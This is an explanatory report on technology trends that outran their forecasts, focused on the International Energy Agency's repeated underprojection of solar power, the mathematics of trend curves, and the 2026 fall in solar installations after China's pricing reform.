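# Technology trends that outran their forecasts: which continued, which stopped, and what they imply for AI

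## What does it mean for a trend to outrun its forecasts, and in what ways can it end?

Technology forecasts estimate how fast a technology will spread, improve or become cheaper. Governments use them to plan power grids, and companies use them to decide which factories to build. These forecasts are often wrong, but in a few well-known cases they were too low for many years. Forecasters expected a technology to level off, and when it kept growing, they predicted that it would level off from its new, higher level. Solar power is the standard example. Oil and gas output from shale rock also rose well beyond official forecasts after US drillers learned to extract them with horizontal wells and hydraulic fracturing.

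Other fast trends did level off. The clock speed of computer processors (the number of cycles a chip runs through each second) climbed for decades, then almost stopped climbing around 2005. Airliners cruise no faster now than they did around 1970. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI), where many forecasts have also proved too low, cite both trends that continued and trends that stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses both. It ridicules forecasters who kept announcing that solar power was levelling off, but also shows the world airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. The essay grants that all exponential growth ends, but argues that it is a mistake to assume it ends on the day of one's analysis. This leaves open whether anyone could have known in advance which trends would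 continue and which were about to stop.

### One bad miss and a run of them

A forecast underpredicts when it falls short of what happened. If a forecaster expects 100 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity and builders install 150 GW, the forecast underpredicted by 50 GW. One such miss is weak evidence of anything, because errors grow quickly the further ahead one forecasts, and even a competent ten-year forecast can miss badly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the error in forecasting a simple trend in technology costs. Suppose random shocks of typical size s disturb the trend each year, and the forecaster estimates its slope from n years of past changes. The expected squared error h years ahead is then s²(h + h²/n). The h term comes from shocks after the forecast, and the h²/n term comes from error in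 the estimated slope. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.1s one year ahead and 5.5s ten years ahead.

Underprediction is systematic when successive forecasts are all too low. If ten forecasts were independent, and each as likely to be too high as too low, all ten would be too low about once in a thousand times. But forecasts from neighbouring years cover mostly the same future, so one surprise can make all of them wrong. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, dates the great productivity gains in shale gas to around 2008 in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). Editions of the *Outlook* published before then that did not predict those gains share one error, and it makes little sense to count it several times.

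Better evidence comes from forecasters who saw the surprise, corrected for it, and then erred the same way again. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes this pattern at the International Energy Agency. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay near that level.

Forecasts that were too low can also become too high. In early 2025, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected 753 GW of new solar worldwide in 2026. It had cut that forecast to 584 GW by October 2026 (pv magazine, *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026) and to 556 GW by the end of November (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). The firm's original forecast for 2026 therefore seems to have been too high.

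### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is someone's view of what will happen. A projection, or scenario, is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, which its publisher may not consider likely. The distinction matters here because the two agencies that critics most often accuse of underprediction mainly publish projections.

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) warns against treating any scenario in the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* as a forecast. The Current Policies Scenario assumes that governments add nothing to the policies firmly in place in August 2026 and let temporary ones lapse. The IEA acknowledges that new technologies tend to spread more slowly in this scenario than they have in recent years. The Stated Policies Scenario also counts official proposals and assumes that governments renew policies with an end date. The EIA gives a similar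 warning about its own annual outlook for the United States. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also renamed its central scenario from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline" and cautions readers not to take it for the most likely scenario.

Assumptions like these can bias projections in the same direction for decades. US tax credits for wind and solar had end dates, so the EIA assumed they would expire, but Congress repeatedly extended them. Partly for that reason, renewable output exceeded the projections. New laws have also tended to reduce the energy used per dollar of output, and the EIA's projections of that figure, made with the same method, were too high. A projection that assumes the law won't change will generally be too low for things lawmakers keep subsidising and too high for things they keep restricting.

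This partly excuses the agencies, because a projection is conditional, and if its condition fails, the calculation may still have been sound. But planners use projections as forecasts regardless of the stated conditions, and some of the misses had little to do with law. EIA attributes the surprise in shale gas to longer wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates. In some years gas production exceeded even the scenario that assumed faster development of the resource, and expired tax credits don't explain that. The IEA also publishes forecasts as well as scenarios. Its *Renewables 2026* is a forecast, and *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), a report by the news agency WAM, presents it as one. Judging each miss therefore requires working out whether the assumptions or the model failed.

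### Three curves

Most arguments about how long a trend will last rest on one of three formulas.

An exponential trend grows, or declines, by a constant percentage per period. A trend that starts at x₀ and grows at rate g reaches x₀(1 + g)^t after t periods. Something that starts at 100 and grows 40% a year reaches 140, then 196, then 274, so it doubles about every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extrapolates solar energy's share of total energy use in this way. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year over a longer period, and solar made up about 0.22% of the total. At those rates, solar's share grows by a factor of 1.39 each year and reaches 20% after about fourteen years, in 2027.

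Solar will miss that date by a wide margin. Total solar capacity passed 3 terawatts (3,000 GW) in early 2026, having tripled in four years, according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025*. That is growth of about 32% a year, well below 42.5%. So solar grew faster than the official outlooks predicted but slower than its own earlier exponential trend. People who cite it as a trend that "kept going" tend to confuse these two comparisons.

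An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and then slows towards a ceiling. The formula is x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − c))), where L is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and c the time when x reaches half the ceiling. At any moment x grows at a rate of r(1 − x/L), so its growth rate falls as it approaches the ceiling. Epidemics have this shape because fewer and fewer people remain to infect. If r is 50% a year and the ceiling is 1,000, the growth rate is 49.5% when x is 10, 25% when x is 500 and 5% when x is 900. Nobody could tell 49.5% from 50% in real data, so early data are a poor guide to the ceiling. The yearly increase in units peaks at 125, when x is halfway to the ceiling, and is back down to 45 when x is 900, the same as when x was 100.

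The experience curve, or Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost is C₁ × N^(−b), where N is cumulative production and C₁ is the cost when N is 1. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A panel that costs $100 when makers have produced 1 GW in total would cost $80 at 2 GW, $64 at 4 GW and about $51 at 8 GW.

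When cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls exponentially over time. Lafond and colleagues compared the two rules on data for 51 products and technologies by making forecasts from many past dates and checking them against the known costs. The rules performed about equally well, mostly because cumulative production had grown along a fairly smooth exponential. The experience curve also had some advantage, because its forecasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. The two rules give different forecasts when annual production stops growing. If makers have produced 8 GW and then produce 1 GW a year, the next doubling takes eight years and the following one sixteen, so cost falls more slowly even though the experience curve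 holds exactly. Whether production really causes the fall is less certain, because cheaper products also sell better.

### The choice of measure

Annual additions are the capacity that builders install in a year, and cumulative capacity is the total in place. The hypothetical series below shows how far the two can diverge. In it, no capacity is retired, and unit cost falls 20% each time cumulative capacity doubles.

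| Year | Annual additions | Cumulative total | Growth of total | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 100% | 64 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 100% | 51 |
| 4 | 40 | 120 | 50% | 45 |
| 5 | 40 | 160 | 33% | 41 |
| 6 | 40 | 200 | 25% | 38 |

Measured by additions, the trend stops after year 3, but the total still more than doubles over the next three years. Cost keeps falling, at a slower rate of 12%, then 9%, then 7% a year, compared with 20% before. A forecast that always assumes flat additions is too low by half in years 2 and 3, and right every year after that.

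Solar looks similar in 2026. SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall by 8%, to 612 GW, in its middle scenario, which would still enlarge the world's total capacity by roughly a fifth. Panel efficiency has risen much more slowly. The IEA describes current panels as 40% more efficient than those that entered the market in 2010, according to pv magazine's *IEA warns global solar growth may plateau at 540 GW annually* (2025). That is a little more than 2% a year over fifteen years, so anyone who had tracked only efficiency would have thought solar was a slow-moving technology.

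### Four ways for a trend to end

In a hard stop, the measure reaches some level and stays there, as the airspeed record has. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes that stop to both physics and money: the last type of engine reached its limit, and there was no will to develop anything better. In a slowdown, growth continues at a smaller percentage rate, as it does for the total in the invented series after year 3. In a temporary pause, the measure stays flat or falls for a while, then resumes its earlier growth. Finally, progress can shift to another measure. When chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds much, they put several processor cores on each chip, and computing power kept rising.

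These labels are hard to apply while events are still under way. According to Øvrebø, the IEA expects builders to install 547 GW of solar in 2026, 14% less than the 634 GW of 2025, and both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect growth again from 2027. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData also expects a recovery from that year. For 2030, the IEA forecasts 632 GW and BloombergNEF 658 GW, each almost exactly the same as that organisation's figure for 2025. If additions take five years to return to their earlier level, calling the drop a temporary pause understates it. The cumulative total would still grow by nearly 3 terawatts over that period, and on that measure the trend has only slowed.

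Analysts disagree on whether solar has been through this before. GlobalData calls the expected fall the first since 2018, while SolarPower Europe calls it the first in over 20 years. If solar has already recovered from one dip, there is some reason to expect it to recover from the next. The IEA's 2025 Current Policies Scenario had additions averaging 540 GW a year through 2035, as pv magazine reported. The agency has a long record of flat forecasts that proved too low, but this one looks about right for 2026.

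### The five cases

Solar, shale, clock speed, airliner speed and the cost of reading a human genome are all well-known fast trends, but the evidence that forecasters repeatedly underpredicted them is uneven. There is good evidence for solar. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a journal study summarised by pv magazine, examined every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and found that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, while those for solar had largely fallen short. For shale, EIA finds that crude oil production rose faster than its own central projections across successive editions, and that gas production outpaced nearly all of its scenarios from the late 2000s.

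The other three cases need testing against their forecasts. The trends were clearly fast, but forecasters may have predicted that speed, or may have expected too much just before a trend stopped.

| Case | Measure | Who made forecasts | Fast period (rough) | Status in late 2026 | Repeated underprediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | New capacity per year, worldwide | IEA, BloombergNEF, industry bodies | 1990s to 2025 | Additions falling, total still growing | Well documented |
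| US shale oil and gas | Yearly output | EIA | From about 2008 (gas) and 2010 (oil) | Output far above older projections | Well documented |
| Processor clock speed | Cycles per second | Chip makers, industry roadmaps | 1970s to about 2005 | Nearly flat; more cores per chip | Needs testing |
| Airliner cruise speed | Speed of airliners in service | Aircraft makers, airlines, governments | 1930s to about 1970 | Flat; the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 | Needs testing |
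| Genome sequencing | Cost of reading one human genome | Few formal forecasts | 2001 to the mid-2010s, steepest from about 2008 | Far cheaper than in 2001; slower fall since the mid-2010s | Needs testing |

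## How badly did the International Energy Agency underpredict solar power, and why?

Most of the evidence that forecasters underpredicted solar power concerns the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes every autumn. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that climate modellers often calibrate their own scenarios to the WEO. A projection that is too low for solar can therefore carry over into studies of how to cut emissions. Each edition contains several scenarios, and critics have mostly tested the central one, which the IEA called the New Policies Scenario from 2010 and renamed the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019.

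### The record, edition by edition

In 2000 the IEA expected the world to have a total of 18 GW of solar capacity by 2020, according to an article on Energy Bulletin. Levi notes in *Why We Fail to Correctly Project Renewable Energy Growth* that about 17 GW was installed in 2010 alone.

Later editions gave higher projections but still fell far short. The table below covers five of them. The 2010 projections come from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) and pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, and the 2012 projection comes from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. The 2015 figures come from Breyer's *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (2015) and Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024). The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar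 PV* (2018), and the 2020 projection from Evans's *Solar is now 'cheapest electricity in history', confirms IEA* (2020). The 2024 figure for actual installations comes from a pv magazine column by researchers at LUT University in Finland.

| Edition | Scenario | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Source gives no name | About 85 GW in total by 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2010 | Source gives no name | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
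| 2012 | Source gives no name | 550 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2030 | Exceeded by 2018 |
| 2015 | New Policies | Additions averaging about 34 GW a year | About 50 GW in 2015, 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2015 | New Policies | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | New Policies | Additions of 90 GW in 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2020 | Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Additions of nearly 500 GW in 2030 | 593 GW in 2024 |

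World solar capacity reached the 2010 edition's projected total for 2024 about four years after publication, and passed the 2015 edition's projected total for 2050 after about eight. Units may explain part of the gap in some rows, because some organisations rate solar capacity by the panels' direct-current output and others by the smaller alternating-current output to the grid. This can change a comparison by perhaps a fifth, which matters for the last row but is very small relative to the gaps in most of the others.

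### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, made this record famous with a chart. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he plotted the solar projections from 13 editions published over 16 years, each as a separate line of annual additions. A thick black line showing actual installations climbs steeply, while the projections branch off it one after another and run roughly level or downwards. The chart begins with the 2002 edition, although the IEA had published some solar figures before then. Hoekstra has since added later editions.

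He plotted annual additions, which makes the misses more striking than a chart of cumulative capacity would. Cumulative projections would all slope upwards, and the IEA would look merely slow. But annual additions are what panel manufacturers and grid planners need to know, and they show the IEA's assumptions most clearly.

The chart is also stronger evidence of systematic underprediction than 13 overlapping projections might suggest, because it shows the first year of each projection, and each first year covers different installations. For example, the 2012 edition's first-year figure is for 2013, and the 2013 edition's is for 2014. According to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), almost every edition since 2002 was already wrong in its first year. A forecaster who was as likely to be too high as too low would not produce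 that record.

### The 2015 edition in numbers

The world had about 180 GW of solar at the start of 2015. Builders were on course to install at least 50 GW that year, but the New Policies Scenario assumed an average of about 34 GW a year. Adding 34 GW a year to 180 GW gives 486 GW at the end of 2023 and 1,404 GW at the end of 2050. Evans and Viisainen report that the scenario had 1,405 GW in 2050, so constant additions reproduce that figure almost exactly.

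The actual total at the end of 2023 was 1,610 GW, 1,124 GW more than this calculation gives. If the scenario had started from 50 GW a year and stayed there, it would have reached 630 GW by then. Starting too low accounts for 144 GW of the error, and assuming no growth in annual additions accounts for the other 980 GW. The campaigning network Energy Watch Group complained at the time, in *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation*, that the IEA had used outdated installation data. The complaint was fair, but newer data would have removed only about an eighth of the error.

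In the calculation, the total grows by 19% in the first year and by less than 8% in 2023. The actual total grew by an average of about 28% a year over the period.

### What the IEA got right

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), the most thorough check on the IEA's record, found that the agency was largely right about total energy demand but that its solar projections were too low. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University compared two kinds of scenario with what happened. Outlook scenarios start from current policy, and normative scenarios work backwards from a goal such as limiting global warming. In their pv magazine column, they add that the IEA underpredicted variable renewable electricity in general, though solar most of all.

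In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke examined the study's data independently and found a more mixed record. The outlook scenarios tracked energy demand well, except during the financial crisis and the pandemic. Editions from 2006 to 2008 projected an enormous rise in coal power, but the IEA had cut that projection substantially by 2010. Normative scenarios since 2010 have included too much nuclear power and too little solar.

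World energy demand was easier to forecast than solar because it grows slowly and in nearly a straight line, and a mistake about a small growth rate causes only a small error. If a forecaster expects demand to grow 1% a year and it grows 2%, the forecast is about 10% too low after a decade. Solar was growing much faster. Creutzig found that the IEA had expected growth of between 16% and 32% a year from 1998 to 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. A total that grows 38% a year is 25 times as large after a decade. A forecast of half that rate, 19%, would make it only 5.7 times as large, so the actual total would be more than four times the forecast. The IEA could have been equally careful about demand and solar and still have had this record, though that doesn't explain why its solar errors were all in the same direction.

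### Did new policies cause the gap?

The IEA denies that it made a forecasting error. In published answers about its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it attributes the gap to policies that governments adopted after each edition came out, which created demand and helped bring costs down. Its main example is China. The IEA article *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019) reports that China's solar target for 2020 rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016, and that China accounted for 75% of the world's growth in solar deployment over the five years to 2017. A projection that holds policy fixed cannot allow for a nearly sixtyfold increase in one country's target.

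Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further. He argues that the IEA and the EIA did their job, which was to model unchanged policy, and that renewables took off because policy changed. He points out that US wind installations fell almost to zero in each year that the main tax credit lapsed. This is good evidence that wind power needed the credit. Solar was more expensive than wind in the 2000s, so new policy probably explains much of the error in editions up to about 2010.

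Policy may also explain why the projections were so flat. Governments often set solar targets as quantities, such as 105 GW by 2020, and a model that assumes just enough construction to meet them will project about the same additions each year. The IEA's 2019 article calculates that the combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year, less than the 97 GW installed worldwide in 2017. But governments kept raising their targets, and China did so several times. Hoekstra told pv magazine that if the IEA's explanation is right, governments must have added large unplanned subsidies every year. If they did so for fifteen years, the IEA could have shown its readers what would happen if governments kept adding them.

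Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found another problem when he compared the IEA's 2017 scenarios in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Renewing policies that were due to expire almost doubled projected annual installations by 2040, and adopting stronger climate policies roughly doubled them again. He concluded that the IEA was treating policy as the main driver of solar, and perhaps the only one. He asked why, in that case, policies that had produced a decade of growth would produce none as soon as the projection began.

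The policy explanation fails more clearly for two other sets of figures. One is the IEA's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, introduced in the 2020 edition. It assumed policies far stronger than any government had adopted, and the IEA said the necessary mobilisation was clearly not happening. Solar additions in the scenario reached around 300 GW a year by the mid-2020s and nearly 500 GW by 2030. The world installed 593 GW in 2024 without those policies. In the 2022 version, additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, a level the world had roughly reached by 2025. Solar grew faster without the policies than the IEA expected it to grow with them, so their absence from the central scenario cannot fully explain why that scenario's figures were too low.

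The IEA also publishes five-year forecasts for renewable power, which, unlike its long-term scenarios, it presents as forecasts. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) compared the editions from 2013 to 2016. Like the long-term scenarios, they projected that annual additions would fall in the first year and then stay at a lower level, although additions had risen every year for a decade. In 2015 the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds. The IEA then forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. By 2020, additions had reached 280 GW. New laws can affect additions within five years, but much less than they can over twenty-five, and a forecaster is free to anticipate them.

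### Were the cost assumptions too pessimistic?

The IEA's correction in 2020 is the best evidence that it had overestimated the cost of solar. Solar farms need no fuel and most of their cost comes upfront, so the price of their electricity depends heavily on the cost of capital, which is what investors charge for their money. The IEA had assumed a cost of capital of 7–8% for all power technologies, depending on a country's level of development. When it reviewed the evidence, it found 2.6–5.0% for solar in Europe and the United States and 4.4–5.5% in China, though 8.8–10.0% in India. Evans reports that the IEA's 2020 estimate of the cost of solar electricity was 20–50% lower than the previous year's, depending on the region.

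The size of that revision is easy to check with a loan calculation. Repaying $1 million over 25 years takes about $89,700 a year at 7.5% interest and about $64,000 at 4%, which is 29% less for the same panels. The IEA could have discovered this without forecasting, because developers were already borrowing at the lower rates. It attributes the cheap capital largely to policies that reduce investors' risk, so cost and policy aren't entirely separate explanations.

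Critics had said for years that the IEA's cost estimates were too high. Breyer told Evans in 2016 that the IEA's estimates of construction costs were 20–30% above actual costs. Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis said that the cost of installed systems was likely to keep falling by 5–10% a year, while the IEA assumed 4%. After a decade, costs would be 66% of their original level at the IEA's rate, compared with 46% at 7.5% a year, the midpoint of Buckley's range.

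Koomey's strongest objection is that the projections were inconsistent with the experience curve, in which the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world had kept installing 100 GW a year for two decades after 2017, when it had about 400 GW. The total would have reached 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings, and panel costs would have fallen by 44–52%. The flat projections therefore implied that panel costs could fall by about half without annual installations increasing.

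The IEA replied in a 2019 article that cheap solar need not mean more solar, because all the panels in a region produce most of their power at the same time of day. As more panels are added, each extra unit of midday electricity is worth less. In the IEA's simulation of India, solar becomes less competitive after 2030, when its share of electricity passes 10%, even though its cost keeps falling. The IEA also noted that additions of onshore wind fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 while wind power was getting cheaper. The effect on value is real and may well restrain solar in places that already have a lot of it, but it can't explain a worldwide levelling-off that begins in the first year of a projection, when most countries had very little solar.

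### Did the model or the institution hold solar down?

Koomey also suspected that the IEA's model contained fixed limits on how much wind and solar a power grid could take. A report he and colleagues published in 2001 had found, as he recalls, three layers of such limits in the EIA's model of the US energy system. They held wind power back even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. But Koomey saw a problem with his conjecture about the IEA, since a limit on solar's share should not matter while the share is tiny. Hoekstra complained that outsiders could not see how the IEA's model worked.

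Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think the model behind the 2022 edition counted only utility-scale batteries and left out those in homes and electric cars, which would have made it harder to balance a grid with a lot of solar. They say this may be one factor that limited solar in the normative scenarios. It could have affected the projections for the 2040s, but it probably had little effect on the errors of the 2000s and 2010s, when grids needed few batteries to absorb the solar they had.

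Some critics allege political bias. The energy economist Claudia Kemfert told DW that the IEA had left out rising nuclear costs and the external costs of fossil fuels, probably for political and economic reasons. Sven Teske, an energy modeller in Sydney, said he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* found that the IEA had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and underestimated renewables. Bias towards established industries would produce these errors, but so would expecting the future to resemble the present, except for the overestimate of carbon capture, which hardly existed. Teske's remark about nuclear power is hearsay, and nobody has shown that anyone at the IEA lowered a solar figure on instruction.

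There is clearer evidence of ordinary caution. In its 2019 article, the IEA calculated that if annual solar installations kept growing at their recent rate of 27% a year, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power technologies built in 2015. The IEA treated this scale as a reason to doubt the trend and warned that without more ambitious policies the annual market might stagnate or decline.

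### Who did better?

The extrapolation that the IEA rejected did well for several years. Growth of 27% a year from the 97 GW installed in 2017 gives 517 GW in 2024 and 656 GW in 2025. The LUT researchers put actual installations in 2024 at 593 GW, and estimates for 2025 range from the IEA's 634 GW to SolarPower Europe's 664 GW. The World Energy Outlook 2018, published only months before the IEA's article, projected additions of 90 GW in 2035. The extrapolation was too high for 2020, and its figure of 833 GW for 2026 is well above the 547 to 612 GW that forecasters now expect.

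Extrapolation from 2010 would have been less accurate. The world had about 40 GW of solar at the end of that year, and at Creutzig's average growth rate of 38% it would have had about 3,600 GW by the end of 2024. The actual total was roughly 2,300 GW, so the forecast would have been about 60% too high. But the IEA's 2010 projection for 2024 was 180 GW, which was too low by a factor of about thirteen. Simple extrapolation was more accurate than the IEA's projections from either starting point, though in both cases it eventually gave totals that were too high.

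Organisations that wanted solar to succeed often made forecasts that were too low as well. Greenpeace's scenarios of 2007 to 2010, the most optimistic that Creutzig examined, had growth slowing to 24–32% a year, and solar grew faster than that. In *Cracking the code*, Wouters recalls taking part in a 1995 study whose most optimistic scenario had 11.3 GW by 2010, about a quarter of what the world built. In 2002 a leading industry analyst expected annual sales to grow by 1 GW by 2010, but they reached 17 GW that year. Europe's wind industry association made the same kind of mistake, forecasting 50 GW of wind power for 2010 and then raising that to 75 GW two years later; 84 GW was running by 2012. These forecasters had no reason to protect fossil fuels, which counts against political bias as the main cause of the IEA's errors.

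BloombergNEF also underpredicted solar, even though it sells its forecasts to investors and is free to anticipate new policy. Its 2020 outlook had about 1,530 GW of solar by 2025, when the actual total was a little under 3,000 GW. Greenpeace's most ambitious scenario from the mid-2010s had 2,000 GW by 2025, and a 2017 LUT University scenario for a power system running entirely on renewables had about 3,500 GW. The BloombergNEF and Greenpeace figures use the smaller alternating-current measure, which explains some of their shortfall, but BloombergNEF's forecast was still far too low for one made only five years ahead.

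The LUT researchers were right about the IEA's past errors, but their own forecasts have not been reliable either. Theirs were closer than the IEA's but too high, and they may be too high again. In April 2025 they wrote that the world could be expected to install 1,000 GW of solar a year at some point between 2025 and 2030. The IEA and BloombergNEF now forecast around 650 GW for 2030.

### The revisions of 2020 to 2024

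The 2020 edition's central scenario projected that annual additions would rise steadily instead of levelling off, and that solar output in 2040 would be 43% higher than in the 2018 edition. Evans attributes the change to the lower cost of capital together with a year of new policies, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA also raised its short-term forecast for growth in wind and solar to 25% above its level six months earlier.

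Even these revisions were too small. In the 2022 edition's central scenario, solar reached about 3,000 GW by 2030. The world passed that total in early 2026, though that count uses direct-current capacity, which gives a higher figure. The 2024 edition raised the projection for 2050 by another 30%, to more than 16,000 GW, about eleven times the figure from 2015.

The 2024 edition's projected increase in solar capacity averages about 530 GW a year over the 27 years after 2023, somewhat less than builders installed in 2024 alone. That figure is net of retirements, and panels last about 25 years in the IEA's model, so gross installations in the scenario would be higher towards 2050. Still, the IEA had returned to something close to its old assumption that annual additions would stay level, this time shortly before installations were due to fall.

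## Did solar growth stop in 2026, and was there warning?

Total solar capacity and output are still growing in 2026, but annual additions will probably be 11–15% lower than in 2025, the first clear fall since solar became a large industry. In July the IEA forecast that the world's panels would generate about 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2026 than in 2025, according to Solarserver's *IEA: Photovoltaik überholt 2026 weltweit die Windenergie* (2026). That would match the record increase of 2025, though the growth rate would fall from about 27% to 21%. Output can keep rising this quickly despite lower additions partly because panels installed late in 2025 first produce for a whole year in 2026.

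For 2026, forecasters who had long been too low were too high.

### How the forecasts for 2026 came down

BloombergNEF's early forecast rose steadily from 700 GW in 2025 to 753 GW in 2026 and 780 GW in 2027, pv magazine reports. By December 2025 the firm expected a slight fall instead, and it has since cut its 2026 figure twice. The early forecast for 2026 was 29% above the one issued in October 2026, according to pv magazine, and 35% above the one issued in November.

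| Forecaster and date | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, early 2025 | 700 GW | 753 GW | +8% |
| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | 655 GW | 649 GW | −1% |
| SolarPower Europe, June 2026 | 664 GW | 612 GW | −8% |
| BloombergNEF, October 2026 | 655 GW | 584 GW | −11% |
| IEA, November 2026 | 634 GW | 547 GW | −14% |
| BloombergNEF, late November 2026 | 655 GW | 556 GW | −15% |

Each estimate in the table shows a worse year than the previous estimate did, so even forecasters who saw the fall coming underestimated it. In December, BloombergNEF's margin of error was about 10%, or 65 GW. The October estimate is at the edge of that margin and the November estimate is outside it.

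China accounts for the entire shortfall from BloombergNEF's December forecast, which was 341 GW of new installations in China in 2026 and 308 GW in the rest of the world. The rest of the world has done slightly better than forecast. If it installs at least 308 GW, the October estimate leaves at most 276 GW for China, at least 26% less than the 372 GW China installed in 2025.

### Why sources disagree about 2025

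The IEA first estimated solar additions in 2025 at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and by November it was using 634 GW. BloombergNEF estimates 655 GW and SolarPower Europe 664 GW. The Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (PVPS), a research network under the IEA that compiles its own statistics, puts the total at about 690 GW, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026).

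Much of the disagreement is about China. China's energy administration counted just over 315 GW there in 2025, measured by alternating-current output to the grid, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time*. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) has nearly 370 GW and SolarPower Europe 382 GW. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) has 415 GW, which it acknowledges is above official reporting. SolarPower Europe and PVPS agree on about 43 GW for the United States. The gap between 315 and 370 GW is about the size expected if the larger figure measures the panels' direct-current capacity. In webinar slides for PVPS, de l'Epine (2026) complains that these two measures still confuse market statistics. Small rooftop and off-grid systems probably add to the confusion, because they are hard to count. PVPS estimates that Pakistan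 installed 14 GW in 2025, while the IEA has about 10 GW.

These differences matter little as long as both figures come from the same source. Mixing sources can produce either a small rise (the IEA's April figure of 605 GW for 2025 against SolarPower Europe's 612 GW for 2026) or a fall of 21% (PVPS's 690 GW against the IEA's 547 GW).

Differences in counting probably also explain why GlobalData and SolarPower Europe disagree about whether additions fell in 2018. World additions were close to 100 GW in both 2017 and 2018, so a difference of a few gigawatts determines whether they rose or fell. The length of the run of record years for renewable power as a whole is also uncertain. The IEA's April review gives 23 years, but the Spanish news agency EFE's account of the IEA's November report gives 21.

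### The rush and the collapse in China

Until mid-2025, developers of new solar farms in China could count on a long-term fixed price for their electricity. In February 2025 the government announced that projects completed from June onwards would sell their electricity on the market and compete in auctions for price support. Developers hurried to finish before June. They installed 92 GW in May alone, nearly 30% of the official total for the year, and then construction slowed sharply.

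*Predicting Solar*, by the blogger Cremieux, reports that China connected 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the rush moved many projects from 2026 into 2025. China connected about 240 GW in the first nine months of 2025 and about 75 GW in the last quarter. If it connects another 75 GW in the last quarter of 2026, its total for the year will be about 186 GW, and the average for the two years will be about 250 GW, compared with roughly 280 GW in 2024. So even if developers had spread the projects evenly over 2025 and 2026, China would be building about 10% less than before the reform.

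Market pricing exposes solar farms to low midday prices. A farm that sells 100,000 megawatt-hours a year at a fixed $50 each would earn $5 million. If the market price is zero for a fifth of that output and averages $45 for the rest, the farm would earn $3.6 million, or 28% less. Lenders also charge more when income is uncertain, and China was removing some of the protection that had kept solar financing cheap.

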